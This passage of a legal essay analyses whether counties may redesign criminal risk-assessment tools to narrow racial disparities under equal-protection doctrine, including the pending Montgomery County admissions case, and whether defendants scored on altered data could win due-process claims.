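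In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim distinguishes removing an unfair disadvantage from granting a preference. A developer who finds before release that a model works badly for Black people and fixes it has not taken anything from anyone, because nobody was entitled to the faulty version. Xiang and Raji report that legal scholars disagree about whether *Ricci* permits this. Some conclude that it may forbid correcting a model's results afterwards. Others, including Kim in earlier work, read it narrowly, because the Court gave such weight to the time and money the firefighters had spent preparing. The narrow reading fits Kennedy's remark about design, and defendants do not prepare for a risk assessment as the firefighters did for their exam. It is less convincing for a county that reruns old scores and changes individual ratings.

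In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent concluded that some race-aware training methods should survive even strict scrutiny, as narrow ways of mitigating past discrimination. Since *Students for Fair Admissions* and *Callais*, only governments that can identify the discrimination precisely can make that argument. Xiang and Raji suggested a different defence, that disparate treatment depends on intent and an algorithm has none. But county officials have intentions, and when a rule classifies people by race on its face, a challenger does not also need to prove a hostile motive.

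Aziz Huq and Sandra Mayson ask what equality should require in criminal justice, regardless of what current doctrine allows. Huq's *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019) proposes judging a tool by the net burden it places on a racial minority over time. If detention prevents violence in a Black neighbourhood, residents gain safety, but they also lose the wages and care of the people detained. Net burden is a better guide to harm than an impact ratio because it includes effects on victims as well as defendants. But it is much harder to measure, and it could require a higher detention threshold for Black defendants, which courts would almost certainly reject.

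Mayson opposes both hiding race from the tool and forcing its results to be equal. She argues that each distorts the prediction without changing the conditions that produced it. She would keep accurate predictions and respond to high risk with support instead of jail wherever possible. A county could follow her advice without any racial classification, and the New York text reminders are an example.

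### The view that any racial purpose is discrimination

The Office of Legal Counsel takes the opposite position. It said in a June 2026 opinion that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination against the group "balanced down" if its purpose is to alter racial balance. On this view, a county that drops a question to narrow a racial gap has discriminated against white defendants.

The argument rests on a sound principle. If a county moved its cut-off in order to jail more Black defendants, leaving race out of the formula would not make that lawful, and equal protection applies to white defendants too. A county that kept adjusting its tool until it reached a chosen ratio between racial groups would therefore be vulnerable to an equal protection challenge.

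However, the Office's position is too broad to apply to every redesign. The Office quotes a statement in *Callais* that strict scrutiny applied if race played a role in a government decision. That statement was a summary of earlier cases, and the dispute in *Callais* was over a map that the state had openly drawn by race. The Office's other main authority is Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case. Justice Kennedy, writing only for himself in a 2007 concurrence, said that schools could consider racial effects when choosing building sites and attendance zones, and that this would probably not trigger strict scrutiny.

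The Office's rule is also hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate-impact claim. On the Office's view, an employer that adopts a less discriminatory alternative to avoid losing at that step would be discriminating. The Office could reply that *Ricci* protects employers with strong evidence of liability, but employers would then have to wait until a practice was probably illegal before improving it.

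### The Montgomery County case

The Supreme Court may soon clarify how much protection a race-neutral policy has. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Roper, Kieser and colleagues, 2026), parents ask the Court to review admissions to selective programmes at four middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. After consultants reported racial disparities in 2016, the district began comparing applicants with pupils from schools of similar poverty and giving weight to whether an applicant had equally able classmates at the local school. According to the petition, the Asian American share of invited pupils at one science programme fell from 45.6 to 31.5 per cent.

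During the Covid-19 pandemic the district switched to a lottery. Pupils need a test score at or above the 85th percentile to enter, but the district calculates percentiles separately for richer and poorer schools. According to Roper and colleagues, pupils from the lowest-poverty schools needed a mathematics score at the district's 93rd percentile, compared with the 60th for those from the highest-poverty schools. A risk tool that ranked each defendant against people from similarly poor neighbourhoods would work much the same way.

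The lower courts dismissed the parents' case because the Asian American share of admissions had not fallen below the Asian American share of applicants. The Supreme Court's *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026) docket records that the justices agreed on 19 October to decide whether a plaintiff "challenging a facially neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory" must prove that "the targeted racial group suffered an aggregate disparate impact", measured "relative to its share of the applicant pool". The parents had asked more broadly whether they needed to show any disparate impact before a court could consider intent.

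On 6 November the Supreme Court extended the deadlines for the main briefs to 10 December 2026 for the parents and 19 January 2027 for the school board. The docket listed no later filings as of 22 November.

Federal appeals courts disagree about the answer. The First and Fourth Circuits have rejected claims by groups that remained well represented. The Second Circuit let a similar claim proceed in New York even though Asian American admissions had risen in some years, because the policy still excluded particular pupils. The Third Circuit also accepts other kinds of proof. Barley, Sagar and McKay (2026) argue for the school board in *Brief in Opposition* that the split is exaggerated, since all four courts require both a discriminatory purpose and some discriminatory effect. They add that the lottery was a response to the pandemic and that nobody has identified a biased statement by the officials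 who adopted it.

Ilya Somin, a law professor whose wife represented the plaintiffs in the earlier Virginia case that the Fourth Circuit followed, opposes the benchmark. In *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students* (2026), he warns that it would allow deliberate discrimination against any group that continued to do well. He is right that a group's success does not disprove a plan to harm it. But without any measure of effect, courts would have to examine the motives behind policies that had hurt nobody.

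Suppose a race-blind redesign raises the number of low-risk ratings from 420 to 472 among 1,000 Black defendants and lowers it from 600 to 565 among 1,000 white defendants. White defendants, who are half of those scored, would still receive 54 per cent of the low-risk ratings.

If the Court answers yes, and judges apply the rule to risk tools, a white defendant's challenge to this redesign would fail immediately. When there are two groups, the group with the higher favourable rate always receives more than its proportional share of favourable ratings. A county could therefore close the gap completely without facing such a claim.

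If the Court answers no, the white defendant could point to the fall from 600 to 565, or to a worse rating of their own. The case would then depend on the county's purpose, judged by the reasons officials gave at the time. The justices did not agree to decide whether wanting to narrow a racial gap is itself a discriminatory purpose, so a "no" would not make the redesign illegal, but courts would examine more counties' emails and minutes. *Mullin v. Doe* (2026) may help the officials. As Barley and colleagues describe it, the Court found in that case that a strong race-neutral explanation outweighed officials' openly hostile remarks. A county has such an explanation if it drops a question because validation found it useless, but not if its only recorded aim was a ratio of 0.8.

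### The right to accurate information at sentencing

A defendant scored on altered facts may have a claim that does not depend on race. In *Townsend v. Burke* (1948), a Pennsylvania judge read out an unrepresented defendant's criminal record, including charges of which he had been cleared, and then sentenced him. The Supreme Court overturned the sentence because it rested on assumptions about his record that were "materially untrue". A false record can violate due process if the defendant has no fair chance to correct it, though careless mistakes do not always do so.

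In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a jury recommended life imprisonment for Daniel Gardner, but the judge sentenced him to death, relying partly on a confidential section of the presentence report that the defence had not seen. The Supreme Court set the sentence aside, and Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that due process does not allow a death sentence based on information that the defendant had no opportunity "to deny or explain". The case is less secure as a precedent for non-capital sentences because it involved the death penalty and no single opinion had a majority.

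Eric Loomis relied on both principles in Wisconsin. Prosecutors had charged him over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it, and pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when refusing probation.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered Loomis's complaint about the secret formula by saying that he could check the facts that went into the score, because they came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire. It distinguished *Gardner* on the ground that the judge had not seen the formula either. This is a poor answer to the complaint about secrecy, because a defendant is no safer when the judge cannot check the calculation either. But because the court relied on Loomis's ability to check the inputs, its decision depends heavily on those inputs being true.

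Loomis also objected that COMPAS used his sex. The court replied that separate norms for men and women made the scores more accurate, which benefited both defendants and the justice system. It added that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex. A county could not simply extend this reasoning to race. Loomis had not brought an equal-protection claim, courts review sex classifications less strictly than racial ones, and accuracy is not among the compelling interests recognised in *Callais*.

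In addition to the warning about possible racial bias, presentence reports must include warnings to judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend, that nobody had yet validated COMPAS for Wisconsin's population, and that its developers did not design it for sentencing. None of these warnings covers altered data. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence.

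### Whether a defendant scored on altered facts could win

If a repaired tool scores a white defendant with three prior arrests as having four, *Townsend* fits well, because the score assumes something false about the defendant's criminal record. *Loomis* also helps, because the court's reassurance that defendants can check their inputs no longer holds if the software changes those inputs after the check.

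Under Wisconsin law, a defendant challenging a sentence would still have to show that the information was inaccurate and that the judge actually relied on it. Loomis's judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. A defendant would probably lose if the rating was high both before and after the alteration, but would have a serious claim if the extra arrest moved it from medium to high. The defence cannot tell which happened without the score calculated on the true facts.

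If the correction makes the tool count a Black defendant's five arrests as four, the defendant has no reason to object, but the prosecutor might. Due process protects the defendant, not the state, so the prosecutor would have to rely on sentencing statutes or court rules to argue that the judge received misleading information.

*Townsend* and *Gardner* both concern sentencing, so they apply less directly to bail hearings. A detained defendant could still argue that a meaningful hearing requires accurate facts, and in Illinois could also use the statutory right to challenge the tool's validity.

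The claim would be much weaker if the vendor altered only the training labels, because the defendant's own record would be correct, as it was in *Loomis*, and the false information would concern other people. The defence would do better to attack any rearrest rate that the vendor calculated from the altered file and showed to the judge, since that rate would be a false reason for the sentence. If the vendor knew and said nothing, the defence could add that, as in *Gardner*, it had no chance to answer.
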